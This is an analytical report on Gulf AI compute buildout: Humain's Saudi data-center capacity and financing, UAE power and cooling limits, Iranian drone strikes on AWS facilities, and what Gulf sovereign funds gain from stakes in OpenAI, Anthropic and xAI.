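Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco had its first machines, which use AMD's MI355X GPUs, serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The venture also gives Humain a second chip supplier in AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. Humain remains subject to US export controls, however, because AMD's advanced chips are American too.

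*Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported on the day the AMD systems went live that Amazon's Saudi cloud project would be ready to launch within the year. A launch would not show that anything close to 150,000 GPUs had arrived, because a cloud service can open with ordinary servers and few AI chips.

The October expansion is the most useful guide to the near future because it has dates and modest numbers, but its 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips still depend on final agreements, EconoTimes reports.

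The larger buildings will come later. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* reports the groundbreaking at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea that is part of the NEOM development. MEA Tech Watch's *HUMAIN and DataVolt begin 100MW AI data centre development at NEOM’s Oxagon* gives 2028 as the expected start of operations, though Nexithon Technologies expects capacity to arrive in stages from late 2027. In Riyadh, Humain was still inviting bids for the Al-Saad building in October 2026, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). If it signs a contract early in 2027 and construction takes 18 months, as it did for Khazna in Abu Dhabi, the building will be finished in the second half of 2028.

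### Who will use the machines

Most of the capacity Humain has assigned is for foreign companies. The unnamed American customer is to take 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October expansion, with a target date of June 2027. Humain has agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts for the next models from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, half of what Humain and DataVolt are building there, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

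Adding xAI's 500 megawatts brings the total for foreign companies to about 650 megawatts, not counting Amazon. This may be a little high, since the unnamed American customer could be xAI.

The October plan gives Humain's own cloud service 20 megawatts, due in July or August 2027. Humain has not named a customer for the 14 megawatts of B300s, which may also serve the cloud business. Saudi companies and government bodies can rent from the cloud service, but so can foreigners. Aramco will be a customer as well as a shareholder, and plans to use Humain's machines for AI in its industrial operations, according to Abdel Azim.

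Humain's own model work, chiefly the Arabic model Allam, has to use whatever computing capacity is left. On the assumptions used for Abu Dhabi, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take more than seven months on the 6,000 or so B300s in the first phase, and Humain could not rent them out during that time. The same run would take about two and a half months on the 18,000 GB300s promised in 2025. Training future models is one of the stated purposes of the GB300s, so whether and when they arrive matters more to Humain as a developer than most of the gigawatts in its plans. Humain could also use halls that have no tenants yet for its own models, as Nexithon Technologies suggests, but it would then bear the full cost of the machines.

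The roles differ from deal to deal. If Cohere trains a model in Riyadh on machines reserved for it, Cohere is the developer and the controller, and Saudi Arabia is the host. Under Humain's agreement with Reflection AI, an American company that makes open-weight models, Humain will run Reflection's models on Saudi infrastructure, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). Humain would control what the machines run and hold its own copy of the weights, although Reflection did the training. For a government that mainly wants a capable model it can keep using if relations with a supplier go bad, this arrangement is much cheaper than training one. It does not make Humain a frontier developer, and Humain would still depend on Reflection for each new version.

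Humain also intends to use investment to attract customers. Amin has said that its planned $10 billion venture fund may be larger, and that Humain will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the kingdom, Hancock reports. This could fill the data centers quickly. But some of the rent would be money Humain had invested in its customers, and the amount would matter to anyone reading its accounts before a share sale.

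The UAE has a long head start. G42 dates from 2018 and already had Microsoft as a shareholder when the PIF created Humain. Humain's AMD machines were working before anything at Stargate UAE, where Epoch AI still counted zero running capacity in mid-November 2026. This lead is small, since Khazna already operated other data centers and had nearly finished 200 megawatts of buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus, while Humain's comparable sites are due in 2028. The Emirati campus is built around one very large user, OpenAI, with Oracle and Nvidia as partners, whereas Humain has spread its agreements across xAI, Amazon, AMD, Cisco, Cohere, Nebius and others. This makes Humain less exposed if one partner leaves, but several of these agreements are preliminary, and a company with so many partners may find it hard to build any one cluster large enough for frontier training.

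### The limits of the PIF's money

The PIF has about $900 billion in assets, more than twice as much as Mubadala, but these include companies and half-built projects that it could not sell quickly. Martin says the fund faces a cash squeeze and falling returns, and is pressing the companies it created to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the planned listing was as much about funding discipline as about making money from the company.

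The war with Iran makes the kingdom's income harder to judge. War in the Gulf raises the price of oil, which helps Saudi Arabia, but it also threatens the tankers that carry Saudi oil through the Strait of Hormuz. In early September 2026, TradeArabia reported that oil was heading for its biggest weekly gain since July as tensions between the United States and Iran rose. Martin's account of the PIF's cash squeeze appeared only a few days later, so any gains from higher oil prices had evidently not freed the fund from the need to economize. Humain said at the time that the war had not delayed its plans.

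Humain's first large sum from a new shareholder is $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. This hardly adds to Saudi Arabia's overall funds, because the government owns most of Aramco and depends heavily on its taxes and dividends. Aramco cannot pay the treasury the cash it puts into data centers.

Humain also borrows, because it must pay for chips and substations long before tenants pay rent. On November 8, 2026, it signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. According to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026), up to $293 million is for GPUs, enough for about 25 megawatts of computing, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt.

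The grid loan is larger than the GPU loan, but it prepares for 40 times as much capacity. Grid connections are cheap compared with chips and take a long time to build, so it makes sense to start them before tenants have signed. At Epoch AI's all-inclusive estimate for Stargate UAE of $38 million per megawatt, 25 megawatts would cost $950 million, and the GPU loan covers less than a third of that. Humain will have to find the rest elsewhere or pay far less than Epoch's rate.

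Both loans fall under a non-binding January 2026 framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 megawatts, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. Humain and Infra have signed for more than half of the money, but the GPU loan accounts for only a tenth of the megawatts. They have not disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has drawn, according to Nexithon Technologies.

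So far, the Saudi state has been moving money between its own institutions. The share sale and a planned $2.5 billion data center fund, for which Humain is approaching local and international investors, would better test outside demand. Davis warned that if Humain lists in 2029, most of its construction spending will still be ahead of it. Investors may well ask for a low price as a result. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that foreign shareholders would also help Humain prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's, since Saudi Arabia does not yet have the UAE's favorable export status.

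At Epoch's figure of $38 million per megawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost roughly $114 billion, about an eighth of the PIF's total assets. Aramco's cash, the two loans at their maximum amounts and the proposed $2.5 billion fund total $5.8 billion, enough for about 150 megawatts. Humain has other resources, and costs may fall, but neither would close so large a gap.

Humain's plan looks more affordable if the company acts mainly as a landlord and its tenants bring the chips. MEED puts the construction contract for the 100-megawatt Al-Saad building at about $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Nexithon Technologies' figures for another contract, for 250 megawatts, work out to a similar $9 million or so per megawatt. At $10 million per megawatt, buildings for 3 gigawatts would cost about $30 billion. Owning the chips as well would bring the total to nearly four times that. Saudi Arabia can probably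 pay for hosting on a large scale, especially if it borrows against signed leases.

A serious attempt at a frontier model would need less than 3 gigawatts. A cluster like the first phase of Stargate UAE costs about $7.6 billion by Epoch's estimate, which is less than 1 percent of the PIF's holdings but nearly three times what Aramco is paying in. The kingdom therefore has ample capital for one large training cluster, if its rulers put that ahead of other projects, but not for the gigawatts in Humain's plans. The present financing also discourages Humain from keeping a cluster for its own research, because such a cluster would bring in no rent to repay the loan. According to Nexithon Technologies, Infra expects a project to have tenants signed, or in advanced talks, for at least half its capacity before it completes the financing.

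## Electricity supply and exposure to attack

Gulf governments have long told AI companies that the region has spare energy and is a safe place to build. The energy claim is mostly true for the clusters now under construction but doubtful for the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The safety claim became much harder to defend in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers.

### The campus's share of Emirati electricity

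There are 8,760 hours in a year, so at full load the campus would use

5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year

The UAE consumed 174.5 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to official figures in OGN's *UAE renewable energy capacity surges 63-fold in a decade*. The campus would therefore add about a quarter to national demand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same fraction. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 40 percent to the power the computers use, which would bring the campus's total to between 53 and 61 TWh a year if the 5 gigawatts cover only the computers.

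The nearer-term projects are much easier to supply. Stargate UAE would use 8.8 TWh a year at its full gigawatt, or 5 percent of present demand, and its first 200 megawatts would use 1 percent.

Forecasters don't seem to expect the whole campus soon. Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* puts electricity use by all Emirati data centers at 3 TWh in 2025 and a little over 6 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure is less than Stargate UAE alone would need at full load, so the consultancy must expect much of it to be late or lightly used. A report cited by the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad forecasts 12.6 TWh by 2028, up from 5.6, an increase that would cover most of Stargate UAE's gigawatt. The two forecasts probably measure different things, since their figures for current use are so far apart.

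In May 2025, the month the campus was unveiled, the UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, called the growth in demand "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

### What gas, nuclear and solar can deliver around the clock

AI chips run day and night, so each of the campus's planned power sources should be judged by its average output and its output after dark rather than its rated capacity.

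| Source | Capacity | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants, 2025 | 44.4 gigawatts | About 15 gigawatts |
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 gigawatts | About 4.6 gigawatts |
| Solar additions planned by 2030 | 12.1 gigawatts | 2.4 to 3.0 gigawatts, none of it at night |
| Masdar's solar and battery project | 5.2 gigawatts of panels, 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries | 1 gigawatt, day and night |

The gas capacity comes from the trade publication Power Technology, and the average is calculated from OGN's figures. The country generated 192.7 TWh in 2025, of which 32.4 percent was clean, leaving about 130 TWh from gas. The gas plants therefore ran at a third of their capacity on average. Supplying the whole campus from them would raise that to about 45 percent.

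This is the best evidence that the UAE has energy to spare, but the spare capacity is seasonal. The country built many of those plants for summer, when air conditioners run hardest, and some also support desalination. A 5-gigawatt data center would need full power during that summer peak as well. Power Technology expects gas capacity to grow by less than 2 gigawatts by 2035, although Abu Dhabi's state power buyer, EWEC, may be planning more turbines, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026).

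Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, produces about 40 TWh a year, less than the campus would use at full load. Homes and factories already use that electricity, so if the campus took it, gas or solar plants would have to replace it. A contract can label the campus's power nuclear without increasing the country's nuclear generation.

Solar has the most room to grow. The Masdar project pairs 5.2 gigawatts of panels with batteries to supply power through the night. At the 20 to 25 percent of capacity that Aletihad gives for Emirati solar, the panels would average 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts, just enough for a steady gigawatt after losses. The batteries could carry that load for 19 hours. Supplying 5 gigawatts this way would take five such projects, with 26 gigawatts of panels. EWEC's 2030 target for all of Abu Dhabi's solar capacity is a little over 17.5 gigawatts, Chambers reports, and the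 campus is only one of EWEC's customers.

A supply that uses solar by day and gas by night would be easier to build. The UAE had about 56 gigawatts of capacity in mid-2025 and nearly 21 more in the pipeline, according to DEWA's *UAE leads energy and AI integration to build smart and sustainable cities* (2025). That is probably enough for ordinary growth and the first gigawatt or two of AI, but the full 5 gigawatts would need dedicated power plants.

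Saudi Arabia has a bigger grid but faces a similar task. Data centers there may require 2.5 to 5 gigawatts of extra generating capacity by 2030, according to Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much of the planned computing will be installed by then.

### Cooling in desert heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to release outdoors. Nvidia's recent systems carry the heat away in liquid that can be warm and still cool the chips, so fans and radiators can cool the liquid with outside air for much of the year. On the hottest afternoons, the air in Abu Dhabi is too warm for this to work well, and the site has to run chillers, which are in effect very large air conditioners. The chillers add to electricity demand when everyone else's air conditioners are also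 on. For a 5-gigawatt campus, each additional 10 percent of overhead takes half a gigawatt.

Cooling computers by evaporating water saves electricity. Each liter absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat as it evaporates, so removing all the heat from 5 gigawatts of computers would take about 180,000 cubic meters of water a day, as much as 360,000 people use at 500 liters each. Most of it would have to be desalinated seawater, but at about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, desalination would need only about 26 megawatts, or half a percent of the campus's power.

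Supplying water therefore takes less energy than one might expect in a desert. The main drawbacks of evaporative cooling are that it works poorly in the coast's humid summer air and would make the computers depend on desalination plants, which are also exposed in a war. EnterpriseAM reports that Tabreed, a state-owned company that sells cooling to whole districts, is exploring investments in data centers.

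### Price and speed compared with the United States

Gulf solar power is cheap. Abu Dhabi's Al Dhafra plant sells at 1.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour and the Saudi record low is about 1.0 cent, according to Chambers. American industrial customers paid about 8 cents on average in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the Gulf's advantage because the Gulf prices are for daytime power at the plant, without batteries or delivery.

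Gas also costs more than it seems to. If exporters could earn $6 per million British thermal units after liquefaction and shipping costs, burning the gas in an efficient power plant would forgo 3.7 cents of export income per kilowatt-hour. A government that charges a data center less than that is subsidizing it.

If Gulf power were 5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than American power, a one-gigawatt data center running all year would save about $440 million. Epoch AI estimates that a data center of that size, like Stargate UAE, costs $37.9 billion. Written off over five years, that is about $7.6 billion a year, so the power saving would be about 6 percent of the annual write-off. A delay that left the chips idle for three weeks would cost about as much as the cheaper power saves in a year.

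How soon a site gets power matters more than the price. In the busiest American markets, a large new customer can wait several years for a grid connection. In Abu Dhabi, the government controls the power buyer and much of the industry, so it can put a favored project first. This has not produced a visible lead so far, and the first Emirati buildings are taking about as long as those in Abilene, Texas. American developers also avoid the queue by installing gas turbines on site.

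Gulf rules can also slow a tenant down. Most of the region's governments do not let companies buy electricity directly from independent solar plants, which large technology firms often do in the United States. Chambers reports that a data center has to use the state-backed supplier or generate its own power, and that Abu Dhabi offers a license for the latter. The Gulf's advantage will be clearer when a gigawatt site needs all its power at once.

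### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, drones directly hit two facilities in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

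Cloud companies protect against accidents by dividing a region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that one fire or power cut should affect only one group. Customers keep copies of their data in more than one zone. This works if failures are independent, but an enemy can hit several zones at once. In Bahrain, the damage exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

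Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept getting longer. AWS reported another disruption in Bahrain on March 24, after more drone attacks, but gave few details (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). At the end of April it expected repairs to take several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. By then the disruption had lasted more than six months, and AWS was still replacing equipment and had no date for restoring full service.

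Most customers had been able to restart elsewhere from backups. A developer could protect a training run the same way. A saved copy of a model with 1 trillion weights, including everything needed to resume training, takes up about 16 terabytes and would cross a 100-gigabit link in a little over 20 minutes. After an attack, the developer might lose only hours of work, but it would still need another cluster to continue training.

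The power supply is also exposed to attack. On May 17 a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal, but one of the four reactors relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026).

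Iran had already named the new campus as a possible target. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters (via The Straits Times) cited two sources who placed the complex near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

American involvement gets the Gulf its chips, but it also makes the region's data centers more attractive targets for Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made them targets by using them for its military. The Revolutionary Guard's statement fits that account, though Iran might well have hit such expensive buildings anyway if it was trying to harm its neighbors' economies.

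### The redesign of the campus

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September 2026 that Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Besides the likely move to several sites across the country, officials were considering putting some buildings underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also includes drone and missile interceptors and equipment to jam the weapons' signals, and is likely to include blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

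G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. This is compatible with the account from Reuters' sources, who also expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. G42 did not deny that the later phases might move. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or what it would cost.

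### Training and inference across several sites

Spreading a very large training run across sites makes it harder because the GPUs must keep their copies of the model's weights in sync. In each step, groups of GPUs process different pieces of text and calculate how the weights should change. They then average their results, and in the standard method no group can start the next step until this exchange is finished.

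Take 100,000 GB300s split evenly between two sites, training a model with 1 trillion weights on 30 million tokens per step. By the rule of thumb for training FLOP, each step takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about two seconds at 35 percent of the chips' nominal speed. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes of changes every step. To keep up, the link between them must carry

2 terabytes ÷ 2 seconds = 1 terabyte, or 8 terabits, per second in each direction

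If the link were a tenth as fast, each exchange would take 20 seconds and the GPUs would be idle about nine-tenths of the time. A single GB300 can send about 0.9 terabytes per second to other GPUs in its rack, nearly as much as the whole link between the sites can carry. Developers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges inside one building.

Modern optical fiber can easily carry eight terabits per second, and the UAE is small enough that a signal between sites would take only a millisecond or two. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. Researchers have also developed methods in which sites exchange results only once every few hundred steps, at some risk to the quality of the model. Dispersal is therefore more an engineering difficulty than a barrier. However, a cut cable or a power failure at one site can halt the whole run, and an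 inexperienced laboratory would find training across sites harder than Google did.

The change might barely affect an Emirati laboratory, because the first gigawatt is likely to stay in one place and even 200 megawatts could deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It would hurt an American developer that wanted several gigawatts for a single training run.

Inference needs much less communication. A finished model usually fits on a rack or a few racks of GPUs, which can answer a user without help from another site. If a strike destroys one site, the operator can send its users to the others, though service will be slower if those sites are already busy. Some later stages of training can also be split across sites, because the model attempts many problems and separate sites can generate those attempts as long as they periodically receive new weights. However, every site needs its own copy of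 the weights, which gives thieves more places to steal them from.

### Insurance, financing and tenants

War insurance in the Gulf now costs about 20 times as much as before, according to Semafor's *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. Semafor cites an estimate that global insurers have $50 billion of active policies in the Middle East at lower premiums than today's risks would command, so many owners will presumably pay more when they renew. The source of that estimate also notes that data centers, unlike tankers, cannot leave the region.

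An extra insurance premium equal to a small share of a site's value can cancel the savings from cheap power. For the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour below the American price would save about $88 million a year. Epoch estimates that the site costs about $7.6 billion, so extra insurance at 1.2 percent of its value would cost about $91 million a year.

Lenders to data centers are also likely to look harder at the risk of political violence, as MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* warns they will for oil and gas facilities. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that parties negotiating new sites are paying closer attention to force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after events such as war. A tenant wants to stop paying rent if a missile hits the building, while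 the landlord's bank wants the rent to continue.

Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its Middle East investments after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. Investors and analysts in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) expected Europe to gain as businesses spread their data more widely. They expected the UAE to remain active, but perhaps to look abroad for sites.

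The largest projects have kept their partners so far. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. That looks broadly right for the big state-backed deals. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, and in October Humain was planning 50 megawatts for an American customer. But OpenAI made its commitment before the war, and it is much less certain that tenants will sign for the other 4 gigawatts at rents that cover the new defenses.

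Abu Dhabi could also bear some of the risk itself. Losing the first 200 megawatts entirely would cost about 2 percent of Mubadala's holdings, which the emirate could afford, while losing the finished gigawatt would cost about 10 percent. Replacing the chips would be harder than absorbing the financial loss, because it would require new deliveries from Nvidia and continued permission from Washington.

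## What Gulf funds get for their stakes in American AI companies

Unlike its new campus, Abu Dhabi's stakes in American AI laboratories can't be hit by Iranian drones, and so far they have earned it more than the campus has. MGX's paper profit on Anthropic is about $20 billion, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates Stargate UAE will cost. But no Gulf fund appears to have received a copy of a frontier model, or enough votes to change how a laboratory trains or releases one.

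### The main holdings

The funds rarely disclose the size of their stakes, so some figures in the last column are estimates, explained below.

| Investor | Company | Known investments | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | Joined the $6.6 billion round of October 2024; co-led the $122 billion round of March 2026 | Unclear; the March round probably added 1.4 percent at most |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026; joined the $65 billion round of May; bought more when the company listed in November | Roughly 1 to 3 percent |
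| MGX | xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Joined rounds of $6 billion in December 2024 and $20 billion in January 2026 | Unclear |
| MGX | Stargate in the United States | One of four initial shareholders in January 2025, with SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle | Unclear |
| Humain | xAI, now SpaceX | $3 billion in February 2026 | About 1.2 percent of xAI, then 0.24 percent of SpaceX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI | Joined Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025 and several xAI rounds | Unclear |

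"Co-led" can overstate how much MGX paid. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February, and the round totaled $122 billion a month later. If those three companies paid what they promised, the other investors together put in about $12 billion. That is 1.4 percent of the round's $852 billion valuation of OpenAI, and MGX's part must have been smaller.

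MGX's Anthropic stake must be worth at least its $20 billion profit. At the November 19 closing price of $97.17, that is about 206 million shares, or a little over 1 percent of the company. If MGX had tripled its money on average, the stake would be worth $30 billion, or just under 2 percent. If it had bought everything at the May valuation, it would own about 3 percent. MGX was an ordinary participant in the May round, since GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead the round, does not list MGX among the leaders.

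Humain bought a stake in xAI just before SpaceX acquired the company, and the stake was converted into SpaceX shares. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so Humain exchanged a small share of an AI developer for a much smaller share of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. The investment has probably done well. SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion when it listed in June, according to The National (2026), and at the lower figure Humain's shares would be worth about $4 billion.

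Qatar hosts nothing like the Abu Dhabi campus, but Fortune (2026) names Qatar's sovereign fund among Anthropic's backers, alongside those of Abu Dhabi and Singapore. A Gulf state evidently doesn't need to offer a data center to be allowed to buy shares.

Varghese reports that MGX's $49 billion fund closed $4 billion above target and had already invested in 14 companies. Its outside investors presumably want returns, so they would have reason to complain if MGX accepted a worse price in exchange for something useful only to the Emirati state.

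### What a minority shareholder receives

In a private American company, many of an investor's rights come from a contract rather than from the shares. The National Venture Capital Association publishes template contracts for such deals. NVCA (2024) lists information rights, registration rights and preemptive rights among their most common subjects. Information rights usually give the investor regular accounts and budgets. Registration rights help the investor sell its shares on a public market, and preemptive rights let it buy into later rounds so that its percentage doesn't shrink. None of these rights entitles an investor to model weights or research methods.

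A large investor may also negotiate a board seat or the right to send an observer, but American law complicates this for a foreign state fund. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the stake carries certain rights. NVCA (2025) defines these in its model contract as "DPA Triggering Rights", after the Defense Production Act. They include control, access to important non-public technical information, and a board seat or observer. The law also covers involvement in decisions about the technology.

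A fund that gives up all these rights can usually buy a small stake without a review. A Gulf fund that wants to close a deal quickly therefore has a reason not to ask for research secrets, and a laboratory that doesn't want to share them can cite the risk of a review.

Anthropic's shares give outside investors little voting power. One special share gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general vote, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the general vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure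 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

If MGX owns 2 percent of Anthropic, all of it in Class A shares, it has about 1.5 percent of the general vote. Those votes could matter in the unusual case where a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, because that share's votes are then divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Even then, the trust would choose a majority of the board.

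Much larger investors have no general vote. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, both in non-voting shares. In March 2024, an Abu Dhabi state company bought nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CNBC reported at the time that those shares carried no votes and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, so buying shares doesn't give investors a say over the board either.

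Some minority shareholders do get access to models, but through commercial contracts. An October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, after it had supplied most of OpenAI's computing for years. Anthropic's suppliers also have rights beyond those that come with their shares. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes at 9 percent interest, or 13 percent during a breach, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Still, a Gulf state that wanted influence over a laboratory would probably get more of it as a landlord or lender than as a shareholder.

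### Whether the money brings influence anyway

A fund may have influence over a laboratory even if its contract gives it no votes or other formal power. Laboratories need more money every year, and few investors can put in $10 billion at once. An executive who expects to ask the same fund for money again next year will try not to offend it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a 2025 message that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar and that this would probably enrich "dictators", according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He also warned that the implied promise of money in later rounds could give the investors soft power. He proposed seeking purely financial investments, seeing how much Anthropic could raise on those terms, and refusing if the investors asked for more. He still opposed large training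 clusters in the Gulf, arguing that authoritarian governments could use control of AI's supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

The memo is in some tension with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* points out. His distinction between shares and clusters is sound in that a shareholder has no machines to seize and no weights to copy, but it is harder to know in advance whether a company can keep refusing an investor it needs. So far Anthropic seems to have managed this. MGX has bought its shares repeatedly, and two of the large sites Anthropic uses are in the US, New Carlisle in Indiana and Colossus 2 in Memphis.

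OpenAI has mixed investment and infrastructure much more freely. Its deal for Stargate UAE came with Emirati investment in American sites, and the Emirates' wider chip negotiations with Washington also involved promises to invest in the United States. OpenAI publicly defends its projects abroad by saying they give countries an alternative to authoritarian versions of AI. This defense is about what Emiratis will use and doesn't really cover what an investor might ask for in return.

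OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 was a fair test of Gulf bargaining power. In early October it was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock about a $30 billion round, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Emirati funds might together supply up to $10 billion. OpenAI had not chosen a lead investor and offered its shares at a fixed price, valuing itself at $1.4 trillion before the new money, whereas investors normally propose terms and the company bargains.

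By October 25, OpenAI had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, and Emirati investors and the American firm Coatue were leading the round, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in early November, while regional funds were still discussing the round. OpenAI had raised $15 billion by November 12, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It is unclear how much of that came from the Gulf. At the start of December, OpenAI extended the round, by then sized at $20 billion, Pritchard (2026) writes in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*.

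This is the best recent evidence that Gulf investors have some bargaining power. An investor who is hard to replace can get a lower price, and perhaps make the company more receptive to other deals. But the gain is modest. At the new valuation, $10 billion buys about 0.8 percent of OpenAI instead of 0.7, and Coatue benefits from the lower price too. The agreements in Abu Dhabi make the Emirates a better customer of OpenAI and possibly a bigger host, but nothing in them suggests that OpenAI is handing over weights or research methods.

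Saudi Arabia ties the two kinds of deal together more openly, in the conditions of Humain's planned venture fund and in its dealings with xAI. Humain invested its $3 billion in xAI three months after Musk announced the two companies' Saudi data center. Such ties can let a shareholder host an AI company's data centers, but they don't give it control of the company or make it a developer of AI.

The threat to withhold money is weaker when a laboratory can raise it elsewhere. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale after costs. Together, these sums equal nearly two-thirds of Mubadala's portfolio. Amodei's memo had put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, and sixteen months later stock market investors and a few suppliers gave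 Anthropic more than that at once.

Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. MGX's whole $49 billion fund, which it has to spread over many companies, would cover a little over eight months of those commitments. The $10 billion that Emirati funds discussed for OpenAI would cover about seven weeks.

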